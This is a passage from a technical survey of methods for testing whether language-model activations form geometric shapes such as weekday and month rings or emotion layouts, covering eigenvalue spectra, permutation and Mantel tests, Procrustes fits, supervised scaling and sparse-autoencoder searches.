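The order of the months is reflected in the eigenvectors. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) measures this with purity, the fraction of an eigenvector's squared length that lies in the sine and cosine waves for one value of k. The data are counts of how often month names appear near each other in Wikipedia. The four largest eigenvalues are 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76. The purities are 0.99 and 0.86 for one cycle per year (k = 1), and 0.92 and 0.88 for two (k = 2), while a random direction would average about 0.17. Shuffling the month names would lower the purities without changing the eigenvalues.

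The two eigenvalues in a real pair may be only roughly equal. Here, 2.17 is 36% larger than 1.59. Some of that gap would appear even in a perfect ring, because noise splits equal eigenvalues and sorting always puts the larger one first. To estimate the noise, Storan and colleagues cut the text into 40 segments, then repeated two steps 300 times: they drew 40 segments at random with replacement and recomputed the spectrum. They also warn that the eigenvalues' sizes depend heavily on the corpus, and that two corpora with the same symmetry can have "wildly different" spectra.

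Du and colleagues compare the table itself with the closest table in which every entry depends only on the number of steps between two days, and report how much of the real table remains after subtracting the closest one. For a perfect ring, the remainder is zero. Unlike the eigenvalues, the remainder can change if the days are put in a different order.

In some data, the ring isn't in the plane of the first two principal components. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that stated one of 22 times and one of seven days, and read the activation at the word for the day. The first component mostly followed the time, with 99% of its variance between hours. The weekday ring was in the plane of the second and third. Here r₁ compares the variance from time of day with the variance from weekdays, and the equal pair, if there is one, starts at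 the second eigenvalue. Averaging each day's activations over all 22 times would remove most of the variation due to time, so the ring's position in the spectrum depends partly on whether the activations are averaged this way.

### What to compare a spectrum with

An eigenvalue ratio of 2 or a participation ratio of 7 is hard to interpret without knowing what values to expect by chance. The usual way to find out is a permutation test, which recomputes the statistic on shuffled data. Shuffling the labels can't work here because it doesn't change the eigenvalues. Exchanging Tuesday and Friday, for example, swaps two rows and two columns of the Gram matrix but leaves every point where it was. The p-value is therefore always 1.

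Researchers have to damage the data in some other way, and the choice determines what a significant result means.

| What the researcher changes | What stays | What the change destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | All points and distances | Only the match between names and points |
| Entries of the distance table, shuffled | The collection of distances | Which pair each distance belongs to |
| Each vector entry, shuffled across concepts | The mean and variance of each entry | Correlations between entries |
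| Vectors, replaced by random ones | The number of vectors and of entries | Everything the model learned |
| Words, replaced by other words | Model, layer and template | The relations between the chosen words |

Shuffling the distances tests whether they fit together. If Monday is very close to Tuesday, the two must be at nearly the same distance from Friday, and a shuffled table usually breaks that rule. Almost any organised layout can pass this test, including one with a single outlier. For example, nineteen of twenty points might be at distance 1 from each other, with the last at distance 2 from all the rest. The first eigenvalue is then 3.35 and the other nonzero eigenvalues are 0.5, so r₁ is 6.7. A researcher could easily mistake the effect of this one outlier for an important axis running through all twenty concepts.

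Random vectors are an even weaker baseline. In a space with thousands of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to each other, so their eigenvalues are nearly equal. For seven random vectors of 4,096 entries, all six eigenvalues should in theory fall within about 8% of their average. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison for features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into recurring parts. The eigenvalues fell off as a power law instead of following the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes random vectors. This shows that the features aren't scattered at random, but it doesn't explain their arrangement.

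Shuffling each vector entry separately is a form of parallel analysis, a method John Horn proposed in 1965 for deciding how many components to keep. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes the usual rule of keeping a component if its eigenvalue is above the 95th percentile of eigenvalues from data without the correlations. The method has a good record in statistics, but *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) shows that it reliably finds large components and misses smaller ones. The variance that a strong component adds to each entry remains after shuffling and raises the threshold for the other components. In emotion vectors, a strong valence component could therefore cause the method to miss a weaker arousal component.

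This test has a further problem for language models, because its result depends on the axes of the residual stream, which are arbitrary. Suppose someone first rotates the vectors so that the axes are the principal components. The entries are then already uncorrelated, so shuffling has no correlations to remove, and the top eigenvalue of the shuffled data is at least as large as the original. A component that was significant before the rotation no longer is, although the layout hasn't changed.

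Replacing the words avoids that problem and preserves any effects specific to the model, layer and template, but the replacements are hard to choose. Seven kitchen utensils or seven colours would be a better comparison than seven random nouns, because they are related words without a weekly cycle. Weekdays would stand out from random nouns just by being related to each other. The lists should also match the weekdays in word frequency and number of tokens, since a difference in either can create a large component.

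### The eigenvalues of emotion layouts

Choi and Weber used shuffled distances to test emotion layouts in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Their texts come from GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people labelled using 27 emotion categories and a neutral one. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the model's activations for one emotion from those for the other, and used its accuracy on held-out texts as the distance. They kept only the emotions that each model had named correctly at least 100 times, which left 20 for Gemma and 16 for Mistral.

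Classical scaling produces negative eigenvalues when no set of points has distances that match all the accuracies, which can happen because accuracies aren't true distances. Choi and Weber found one or two per layer, making up less than 1% of the total in nearly all layers where the emotions were separable, so this is a minor issue.

At each layer, the researchers computed the ratios r_k, then shuffled the off-diagonal distances, keeping the table symmetric, and recomputed the ratios as a chance baseline. They counted a ratio as significant if it fell in the top 5% of the shuffled values. In Gemma, r₁ was significant in 16 of 42 layers. They consider this consistent with a dominant axis resembling valence, but say it doesn't establish any fixed number of dimensions. They describe the spectra as generally diffuse and do not claim that emotions lie on a low-dimensional surface.

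That caution seems right. If the layers were independent, chance would make about two of the 42 significant, so 16 is a lot. But neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so a single accident in the data could show up in many of them. A valence axis, two clusters or an outlier could also all produce a significant result, and the neutral category is an obvious candidate for an outlier. Identifying the axis requires knowing where the emotions fall along it, which the eigenvalues don't show.

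The participation ratio was about 17 in Gemma, where the maximum for 20 emotions is 19, and 9 to 14 in Mistral, where the maximum for 16 emotions is 15. Gemma's emotions were therefore almost as spread out as unrelated points. Choi and Weber attribute the diffuse spectrum to noise and to variation unrelated to the task. The distance measure may be just as important. Accuracy can't exceed 1, and Gemma's averaged above 0.9 in every layer, so the distances could not differ much.

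In an invented example, the seven weekdays form a ring in perfect calendar order, with accuracies of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 for days one, two and three steps apart. The eigenvalues are 0.54, 0.54, 0.41, 0.41, 0.38 and 0.38, and the participation ratio is 5.8 out of a possible 6. The ring is perfectly regular but barely shows in the eigenvalues. Choi and Weber also tried a scale on which an accuracy of 0.5, the level of pure guessing, counts as a distance of zero. This scale lowers the participation ratio in the example only to 5.4.

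Sampling noise flattens the spectrum further. For an emotion with about 100 usable texts, the classifier's test set has about 40 items, half from each emotion in the pair. If the true accuracy is 0.9, the standard error is nearly 5 percentage points, which is probably as large as many of the differences in accuracy between pairs.

A study that used distances between averaged vectors got a very different result. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, extracted 171 emotion vectors from each of six Gemma 2 models, using the story pipeline described earlier. In the base version of Gemma 2 9B, the participation ratio was 7.3 out of a possible 170. The first component accounted for 29.9% of the variance and the second for 13.9%, so r₁ was about 2.1. The study differs from Choi and Weber's in its texts, emotions, layer and distances,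 so the gap between 17 and 7.3 can't be attributed to any one of these choices. The gap does show that the dimensionality of emotion in Gemma 2 9B depends on how it is measured.

The number of concepts matters too. Chun and colleagues show that a participation ratio computed from a sample is too low, and derive an approximate rule,

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

where P is the number of concepts sampled and Q the number of vector entries. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries per activation. With only 20 emotions, a true value of 50 would come out as about 14, and a true value of 500 as about 19, so a measurement near the ceiling says little about the real figure. With 171 emotions, Hollowell's 7.3 would correspond to a true value of about 7.7. The rule assumes large samples and vectors of similar length, so these are rough figures. It also assumes that the concepts are a sample from something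 larger, which is reasonable for emotions but not for the days of the week.

Hollowell used the same emotions and stories for every model, which makes comparisons between models safer. The first component's share fell from 31.6% in the 2B base model to 26.7% in the 27B one, although Hollowell had predicted that it would rise with model size. The participation ratio rose from 6.9 to 8.4. The instruction-tuned models showed the same pattern. Hollowell also estimated the local dimension, which is the number of directions in which the points spread out around any one of them, at about 4.3 for every model size. The participation ratio and the local dimension can differ because a curved shape takes up more dimensions overall than it has locally. A ring, for instance, is locally a line but needs a plane. Hollowell computed no error bars for either measure.

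Even when the first component dominates, the remaining ones can carry information. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) studied seven instruction-trained models on all 28 GoEmotions categories. When they clustered the activations without labels, the clearest division in every model was into two groups, which mostly separated positive from negative emotions. Yet the effective rank of the 28 average vectors was roughly 8 to 12, out of a possible 27, and simple classifiers could recover much of the finer detail. A map of the first two components would leave out most of those dimensions.

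## Comparing a layout with a reference geometry

A ring of weekdays has the same eigenvalues whether or not the days are in order. To find out whether Tuesday sits next to Wednesday, researchers have to use the points' labels. They mainly do this by correlating the layout's pairwise distances with the reference's, fitting one layout onto the other, or comparing a single axis of the layout with ratings. Each method misses certain kinds of mismatch, and the wrong reference can score well on any of them.

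### Correlating the tables

Representational similarity analysis comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings with computer models. Comparing the activity directly would require matching each neuron to a unit of the model. As *Representational geometry* explains, tables of dissimilarities avoid this problem because the brain's table and the model's table both have one row and one column per stimulus. For the same reason, researchers can compare a model's activations with a calendar.

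*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in three steps: computing the dissimilarity of every pair of items, correlating the resulting table with the table each candidate geometry predicts, and testing the candidates against each other.

The invented week from the previous section had similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for days that are one, two and three steps apart. Seven days make 21 pairs, seven at each distance. Across these pairs, the correlation between similarity and calendar distance is −0.99. It is negative because similarity falls as distance grows. It isn't exactly −1 because similarity drops by 0.3 between one step and two, but by only 0.2 between two and three.

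A rank correlation would be exactly −1, since it depends only on the order of the values. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, recommend rank correlation when the reference predicts only which pairs are closer, and ordinary (Pearson) correlation when it also predicts by how much. Neither correlation changes if all the distances grow by the same factor or the same amount.

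This tolerance is useful because noise inflates distances. Two concepts with identical true vectors will still have slightly different measured averages, so their measured distance is above zero. If the inflation is equal for all pairs, it doesn't affect a correlation. But a concept with fewer example texts has a noisier average, which increases its measured distance from every other concept. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated data that were pure noise, with a slight correlation (0.15) between the noise in neighbouring conditions. The method should have chosen each of two candidate groupings half the time, but it chose one of them in about 77% of runs. They correct this by splitting the data into independent parts, computing the difference between two concepts in each part, and taking the inner product of the two differences instead of squaring one of them. The noise in the two parts is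 unrelated, so it cancels on average, and the method then chose the two groupings about equally often.

### Why a reference needs rivals

The layout of the week correlates at −0.99 with distance around the calendar and at −0.48 with distance along a line from Monday to Sunday. The two reference distances correlate with each other at 0.47, because they agree on 15 of the 21 pairs of days and differ only for days at least four steps apart on the line, such as Monday and Saturday. This overlap accounts for nearly all of the −0.48.

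The opposite mistake, accepting a shape the layout doesn't have, is more tempting. The cut-open week from the previous section doesn't close into a ring, yet it correlates with calendar distance at −0.78. A researcher who tested only the ring would probably report a success and miss that a line fits better, at −0.91.

Experimenters can sometimes avoid this problem by design. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* used a circular reference for a pattern's orientation and ordinary scales for its colour, contrast and fineness. The images combined these features so evenly that the references were almost uncorrelated (about −0.01). The days of the week can't be recombined this way, so their overlapping references have to be compared directly.

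*Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (Yamauchi and Aizawa, 2026) compares models' layouts of 12 emotions with a circle. Each layout's score is the correlation between the average cosine distance between two emotions and their distance on the circle. Before any training on emotions, the text-embedding model mE5 scored 0.57 and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.22. Training the models to arrange emotions in a circle raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.76 for the three models in the main comparison.

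The reference distance between two emotions is the number of steps between them, plus four if one is positive and the other negative, so the reference isn't a plain circle. In a simplified version with six positive and six negative emotions, a perfect circle would score 0.84, while two tight clumps, one for each group, would score 0.90. A score of 0.57 could therefore come mostly from the split between positive and negative emotions, and the two-clump layout is the obvious alternative to test.

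### Twenty-one pairs from seven days

The 21 pairs all come from the same seven points, so they are not independent observations. Each day belongs to six pairs, so an error in Tuesday's vector changes six distances. The textbook significance formula for correlations assumes independent observations. For a correlation of −0.48 over 21 pairs, it gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.014.

Nathan Mantel introduced the Mantel test in 1967 to look for clusters of cancer cases in space and time. It is a permutation test that shuffles the days rather than the pairs of days. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011) describes each shuffle as reordering the rows and columns of one distance table together. The p-value is the share of shuffles that match the reference at least as well as the original order does. A shuffled table still contains the distances between the same seven points,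 so shuffling doesn't change the dependence between pairs.

Seven days have only 5,040 possible orders, so one can count them all. Here are the results for the two invented weeks:

| Layout | Correlation with ring | p | Correlation with line | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed week | −0.99 | 0.003 | −0.48 | 0.044 |
| Cut-open week | −0.78 | 0.003 | −0.91 | 0.0004 |

All four results are significant at the 5% level, including the two with the wrong reference. The null hypothesis is that the names are unrelated to the positions. Rejecting it shows that the layout is related to the order of the week, but it doesn't show whether the week closes into a ring.

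The ring's p-value of 0.003 is also the smallest possible. Starting the week on a different day or running it backwards leaves all the calendar distances unchanged, so 14 of the 5,040 possible orders, including the real one, always tie. The cut-open week reaches the same minimum, so a smaller p-value can't distinguish a ring from an arc.

The limit on the p-value becomes serious with fewer concepts. *Tracing Human Diversity in South America's Southern Cone* notes that five items have only 120 orders. On a ring, ten of these are equivalent, so the p-value can't be below 0.083, and a ring of five concepts can never be significant at the 5% level. For the four seasons, the minimum is 0.33.

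Researchers choosing between references need to know how uncertain the difference in scores is. Schütt and colleagues estimate this by resampling concepts rather than pairs, with replacement, and leaving out any pair made of two copies of the same concept. For the weekdays, which aren't a sample from a larger set, repeating the measurement with new sentences would be more informative.

The Mantel test can also give too many false positives when both tables have structure of their own. Guillot and Rousset simulated two unrelated quantities that each varied smoothly across a map, as temperature and rainfall do. With 50 sites and the strongest smoothness they tried, the test gave false positives 25 to 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 200 sites, the rate rose as high as 55%. Shuffling the sites breaks any link between the two quantities, but it also destroys the smoothness of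 one of them. Two smooth quantities match by chance more often than a smooth one and a shuffled one.

A common fix, the partial Mantel test, adjusts for distance on the map. Its false positive rate was still 27.5% in a simulation that used the site locations and elevations from a study of a parasitic worm in Cameroon.

The test is more reliable when one layout is a fixed set of positions, such as the calendar, than when both are measured, such as a model's layout of emotions and people's ratings of them. If two measured layouts both vary smoothly with a third property, such as how formal the words are, the test may indicate a relationship where there is none.

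### Fitting one layout onto the other

Procrustes analysis moves, rotates, reflects and uniformly scales one layout until its points are as close as possible to the corresponding points in the other. It is named after a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his guests, or cut off their limbs, to fit his bed.

Let X hold the centred positions of the reference and Y those of the model's layout, with one row per concept. If Y has more columns, the researcher adds columns of zeros to X, which doesn't affect any distances. The fit minimises

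‖X − sYR‖²

where R is a rotation or reflection, s is a scale factor, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of all squared entries. At the best fit,

variance explained = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (‖X‖² ‖Y‖²)

where the σ's are the singular values of XᵀY, which measure how strongly the two layouts vary together along matched directions. Some authors report the unexplained part instead. Lisboa, Peres-Neto and colleagues (2014), in *Much beyond Mantel*, call it m², and 0 is a perfect match. For the similarity score in *Patterns of Admixture and Population Structure in Native Populations*, a perfect match is 1.

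When the closed week is fitted to a flat circle of radius 1, both singular values are √(3.5 × 1.43), or 2.24. The squared entries add up to 7 for the circle and 4 for the week, so the variance explained is 4.48² / 28, or 72%. This is the same as the share of the first two components, because the days are already evenly spaced in that plane. The remaining 28% is the bending out of the plane. For comparison, here are the fits of both weeks to three references:

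| Layout | Circle | Half circle | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed week | 72% | 57% | 26% |
| Cut-open week | 64% | 64% | 40% |

The circle fits the cut-open week better than the line does, although the correlations were higher for the line. A line has only one dimension, so it can't match any of the week's arch. The half circle is a fairer comparison because it has two dimensions and open ends, and it fits as well as the full circle. A reference with more dimensions has an advantage that is unrelated to whether its ends meet.

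In other cases Procrustes is the stricter method. The previous section described a ring measured by classifier accuracy, with distances of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97. These correlate with calendar distance at 0.97, but a flat circle explains only 41% of the layout's variance. The large amount that all the distances share doesn't affect the correlation, but it adds to the Procrustes error. Reporting both numbers would show that the calendar order is clear but accounts for less than half of the variance.

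Procrustes also gives an error for each concept, which Lisboa and colleagues consider its main advantage over the Mantel test. In the ring of months, the ambiguous "May" would probably have a large error, whereas the Mantel test's single correlation would fall slightly and one could not tell from it which month was responsible. To test significance, one can shuffle the names and refit each time, with the same limits on the number of orders. Lisboa and colleagues add that the Mantel test is better for hypotheses about distances themselves, such as whether similarity declines with distance.

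### One axis at a time

The simplest comparison correlates one number per concept, such as an emotion's position on the first principal component, with people's ratings of its valence. This directly tests whether a quality increases along that axis, without requiring a theory of the whole layout.

Schütt and colleagues point out that reading out a single direction shows only one projection of the geometry, and a ring seen from the side looks much like a line. In a perfect ring of weekdays, the axis that best matches the Monday-to-Sunday order correlates with it at 0.81, even though the ring has no beginning or end. The first two eigenvalues are equal, so the software could return any axis in the plane, and the correlation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.81.

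Rotation can also hide a match between a layout and an emotion map. Suppose a layout matches a valence and arousal map perfectly, with the two qualities uncorrelated and equally spread, but its axes are turned by 45 degrees. Each axis then correlates at only 0.71 with each quality, although a Procrustes fit or a comparison of distances would find a perfect match. A moderate correlation on one axis can therefore mean either that the layout doesn't match the map or that its axes are rotated. Trying many axes and reporting the best one helps with rotation but makes chance matches more likely.

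### A contest between shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turned the search for rivals into a routine. Their method fits several shapes to the same activations and compares the results on examples left out of the fit:

1. Give each example a label from 0 to 1. For dates, 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1.
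2. Choose a shape by defining the distance between two labels. If the labels differ by δ, the distance is δ for a line, 2 sin(πδ/2) for a half circle, and 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ)) for a full circle. For clusters, it is 0 for equal labels and 1 otherwise. There are also logarithmic versions of the line and half circle, and a circle measured in steps.
3. Use classical multidimensional scaling to turn these ideal distances into target positions in three dimensions.
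4. Find the matrix W that best maps the activations to the targets, using linear regression with a small penalty on large weights.
5. Apply W to the left-out examples and compute the stress.

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two activations, dᵢⱼ is their ideal distance, and both sums run over all pairs. The paper reports −log S, so higher is better, and a layout with every point in the same place would score 0.

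Unlike Procrustes, this method can discard most of an activation and stretch the rest. It therefore tests whether a shape exists anywhere in the activations, even if the shape accounts for little of their total spread. The linear map must be tested on left-out examples because it could fit almost any shape, including a false one, to the examples it was trained on when there are few activations with many entries each. For one of the Llama models, there are up to 500 activations of 3,072 entries each.

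The texts described three people, for example with their birthdays, and ended with a question about them. Tiblias and colleagues tested eight versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 2 to 70 billion parameters:

| What the text states | Question | Winning shape | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Who was first? | Circle | 7 of 8 |
| Date | Who did it in a given season? | Clusters | 8 of 8 |
| Historical event | Who is oldest? | Half circle | 6 of 8 |
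| Start date and duration | Whose ends first? | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 |
| How often | Who does it more often? | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 |
| Time of day | Who was last? | Circle | 7 of 8 |
| Time of day | Who did it in the morning, or another part of the day? | Clusters | 8 of 8 |

The same dates can form a circle or clusters depending on the task, so a claim about their shape has to specify the task. In a separate test on cities, a sphere scored highest in all three models. In Llama-3.2-3B it scored 2.29, against 1.93 for a flat map. The logarithmic results are less certain because, as Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge, the durations and frequencies in their texts were spaced roughly logarithmically.

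The shape that scores best may still fit poorly. When Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels, the circle's score for dates in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 2.93 to 0.86, which is strong evidence that the model's activations reflect the calendar. For time of day in the same model, the circle outscored the other shapes, but shuffling the labels lowered its score only from 1.04 to 0.98. There was a clear circle at the token for the time itself, but it had disappeared by the end of the prompt.

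Some shapes also score higher than others even when the points are random. Points scattered at random in three dimensions, then scaled for the best fit, would score about 1.2 against a circle and about 0.8 against a straight line (using natural logarithms). Distances around a circle vary less than distances along a line, so a random layout matches them with smaller errors. Subtracting each shape's shuffled score from its raw score would make the comparison fairer.

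The margins are often small. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, the circle scored 2.81 for dates and the half circle 2.74. To separate such close results, Tiblias and colleagues refitted each shape to 500 random resamples of the data, and found that the leading shape was significantly better in every task except one. But drawing more resamples can make the error bar on their average arbitrarily small without adding any new texts. The results therefore support the ranking more strongly for this set of prompts than for prompts in general.

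The exception was a question about warm and cold months. With only two groups there is no order to test, and six of the seven shapes got exactly the same score in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Comparing shapes is only useful if they lead to different predictions, and it can't identify a shape that wasn't included in the comparison.

### Distance along the curve

All these methods use straight-line distances, or similarities that behave like them. On a curve that bends back on itself, two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) propose in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that the meaningful distance is the one along the curve.

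They define a concept such as "year" as a set of values with a distance between them. They assume that each value has its own point in the model, and that these points lie on a continuous curve or surface. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their points depends only on the distance d between the values and falls as d grows. They write this similarity as g(d²), where g is a smooth function with g′(0) < 0.

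The paper proves from these assumptions that the length of any path in the model is √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the matching path in the concept. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two points is 2 minus twice their cosine. For a small step of length d in the concept, the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the distance in the model is about √(−2g′(0)) × d. Adding up many small steps gives the length of the whole path. For example, if the cosine between nearby years were 1 − d²/50, each year would add 0.2 to the path and a decade would add 2, however much the path bent.

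A layout can match its reference and still score poorly when researchers correlate distances across all pairs of points. In embeddings of the 365 dates of the year, Modell and colleagues found that cosine similarity followed calendar distance for nearby dates but not for distant ones. To estimate distance along the curve, they connected each point to its nearest neighbours, using the fewest neighbours that kept the graph connected, and measured the shortest route through the graph. The lengths of these routes correlated with calendar distance at 0.97.

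The years from 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small were a harder test. Their points were almost perfectly in order along a curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances between them didn't match an ordinary timeline. Modell and colleagues then tried a scale based on log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation between the two sets of distances reached 0.99. This scale makes the step from 1998 to 1999 nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Both timelines have the same order, so a test of order alone couldn't have distinguished them. But the researchers tried the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than it would be for a scale chosen in advance. A new set of years or another model would test the scale properly.

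The embeddings of dates and colours matched a simple reference less closely, and only after Modell and colleagues reduced them to a few principal components. The discarded components often had clear structure too. Estimates of path length are also fragile, because a single false link between two distant parts of a curve can shorten many paths.

The method also needs many points. With seven weekdays in a ring, each linked to its two neighbours, the shortest route between two days mostly counts the steps between them, and the graph contains no points from the gaps between days. The method further requires a reasonable distance to test, which Modell and colleagues say may be difficult to find for some concepts, such as emotions.

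## Testing for a calendar ring

Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles while searching two models for representations that need more than one dimension. They released the work in 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Their search did not use calendar order, so checking that a layout is a closed ring in that order takes further tests.

### How the search worked

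The search relied on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks that researchers train on a language model's activations. An SAE approximates each activation x as a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The weights z can't be negative, and nearly all of them are zero for any given activation. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty for using many non-zero weights. Each vector d and its weight form an SAE feature, which is active when the weight is above zero.

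Each SAE feature is a single direction, so representing a circle takes several features. Engels and colleagues reasoned that an SAE would use many features pointing at different parts of the circle, with only a few active at a time, because using just two to span the circle's plane would require both to be active at nearly every point and so incur a larger sparsity penalty. When they trained an SAE with ten features on an artificial circle, it learned this arrangement. Neighbouring features then point in similar directions, so grouping features by direction should put a whole circle into one group.

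The researchers sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. They then rebuilt the model's activations using only the features in one cluster, skipped the tokens where none of those features was active, and plotted the principal components. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye and found the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component varied with how strongly the features were active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

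Mistral 7B's SAE had 65,536 features, too many for the same clustering method. Engels and colleagues instead linked each feature to the two most similar ones, removed links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters at layer 8. They inspected roughly 2,000 and found the days and months again, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. They found no other obviously interesting shapes.

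This method suits calendars because it only needs neighbouring features to be similar. Suppose each day of the week has one feature, and the seven features point in evenly spaced directions around a circle. Neighbouring days then have a cosine of 0.62, which is above the cutoff, so the links form a chain around the whole week even though Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90. The method would miss four seasons spaced the same way, because neighbouring seasons would have a cosine of 0.

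When Engels and colleagues projected Mistral's ordinary activations into the plane they had found, the weekdays formed a circle there too, which suggests that the circle was not just a product of the SAE. *Arithmetic in the Wild* lists four later papers that report circular layouts for cyclic concepts such as weekdays and months. Finding a circle does not show that a model calculates with it. Engels and colleagues changed models' answers by intervening on the circles, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama-3.1-8B does the sums another way.

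### Can the shape be broken up?

Real features may not be exactly reducible or irreducible in the sense defined earlier, so Engels and colleagues measure the degree with two scores. The separability index, which tests for independent parts, is

S = min I(a; b)

where a and b are a point's coordinates after rotating the axes, and the minimum is over all rotations. I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much one coordinate reveals about the other:

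I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of points with coordinates a and b, p(a) is the share whose first coordinate is a, and p(b) is the share whose second coordinate is b. To estimate I, the researchers tried 1,000 angles and, for each angle, counted the points in each cell of a 40-by-40 grid.

A map of places would score 0 if latitude and longitude were independent. Less obviously, a perfect ring of four seasons also scores 0. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the seasons are at the corners of a square, and knowing whether a season is on the left or right doesn't help predict whether it is at the top or bottom. The layout could just as well represent two independent yes-or-no facts. Seven evenly spaced days score about 1.95 bits, since no rotation makes their coordinates independent.

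The mixture index looks for features that are never active together:

M = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

Here f is a point, v a direction, c a shift and E an average over all the points. In a plot, this means placing a narrow band where it contains the largest share of the points. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the band's half-width is a tenth of the points' typical distance from its centre line.

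Suppose the horizontal axis measures how strongly a text is about poodles, the vertical axis measures how strongly it is about beagles, and no text is about both. If 70% of the texts are about poodles, a band along the horizontal axis contains at least 70% of the points, so M is at least 0.7 and the plot is probably a mixture of two features. Three tight clumps at the corners of a triangle give an M of 0.67. Seven tight clumps in a ring give an M of only 0.29, because the band is too narrow to cover more than two of them.

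To rank GPT-2's 1,000 clusters, Engels and colleagues averaged the scores over several pairs of components and multiplied S by 1 − M. The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. This is good support for the scores, but the researchers had already picked out these three circles by eye. The months also fell to 105th under a different formula, which ranked each cluster by the worse of its positions on the two scores. Several clusters that scored higher than the weekdays had no shape that anyone recognised.

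Neither score uses the names of the points, so the next step is to add the calendar.

### A ring test

Anyone with one vector per day can run the following test:

1. Compute the eigenvalues and check that the first two are close and the third is much smaller.
2. Plot the days in the plane of the first two components, measure each day's distance from the centre, and divide the standard deviation of these distances by their mean.
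3. Find the shortest closed tour, which is the shortest route that visits every day once and returns to its start. Check whether it follows the calendar.

The first step can go wrong if the vectors still vary with something else, such as the time of day in the sentences that Gupta and colleagues used. In that case, the ring's two components explained 13.5% and 11.5% of the variance, a ratio of about 1.2, but they came second and third, after a time-of-day component that explained 19.5%.

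The spread in the second step is 0% for a perfect ring, about 35% for points scattered evenly over a disc, and 52% for a round normal distribution, which is densest in the middle. The distances must be measured in the plane, because seven unrelated points in the full space can also be equally far from their centre. Even in the plane, a small spread doesn't prove that the points form a ring, since three tight clumps at the corners of an equilateral triangle also have almost no spread.

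The third step checks whether the shortest tour follows calendar order. As with the shuffles in the previous section, the starting point and direction don't matter, so n concepts have (n − 1)!/2 different tours. If the names had nothing to do with the positions, each tour would be equally likely to be the shortest, so there would be a 2/(n − 1)! chance of passing this step by luck.

| Concepts | Possible tours | Chance of calendar order |
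|---|---|---|
| Four seasons | 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Seven days | 360 | 1 in 360 |
| Twelve months | 19,958,400 | about 1 in 20 million |

Finding the four seasons in the right order is therefore almost no evidence, while finding all twelve months in order can't plausibly be an accident. The result for the days is strong, but how strong depends on the alternative explanation. Suppose a model separated the weekend from the working days and otherwise placed the days at random. The shortest tour would then keep Saturday and Sunday together, which leaves 120 possible tours, so the chance of passing rises to 1 in 120.

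Gupta and colleagues ran the tour test on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, using distances in the full activation space. The shortest tour followed the calendar for every ring they fitted. In Llama, the days also kept their order at every layer from 2 to 28. The layers aren't independent, so their 1 in 360 chances can't be multiplied together. The three models aren't fully independent either, since they learned from similar text.

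### Horseshoes

Engels and colleagues found a circle for the years of the twentieth century, as they did for the days of the week and the months. But these years don't form a cycle, since 1900 doesn't follow 1999. Their circle is probably an arch like the one the cut-open week formed earlier, an artefact that statisticians have known for decades and call a horseshoe.

*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* traces the discovery of the horseshoe effect to the statistician David Kendall, who in 1970 was working on how archaeologists put finds in order. Psychologists call it the Guttman effect. Ecologists see it too. In one Belgian survey, a strong horseshoe in the ecological data closely followed altitude.

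The paper derives the shape for points spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 1. It replaces the distance d between two points with 1 − e^(−d), which grows more slowly as the points get further apart, so long distances count for less. Apart from scale and a constant, the positions of a point x on the first two components are then

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

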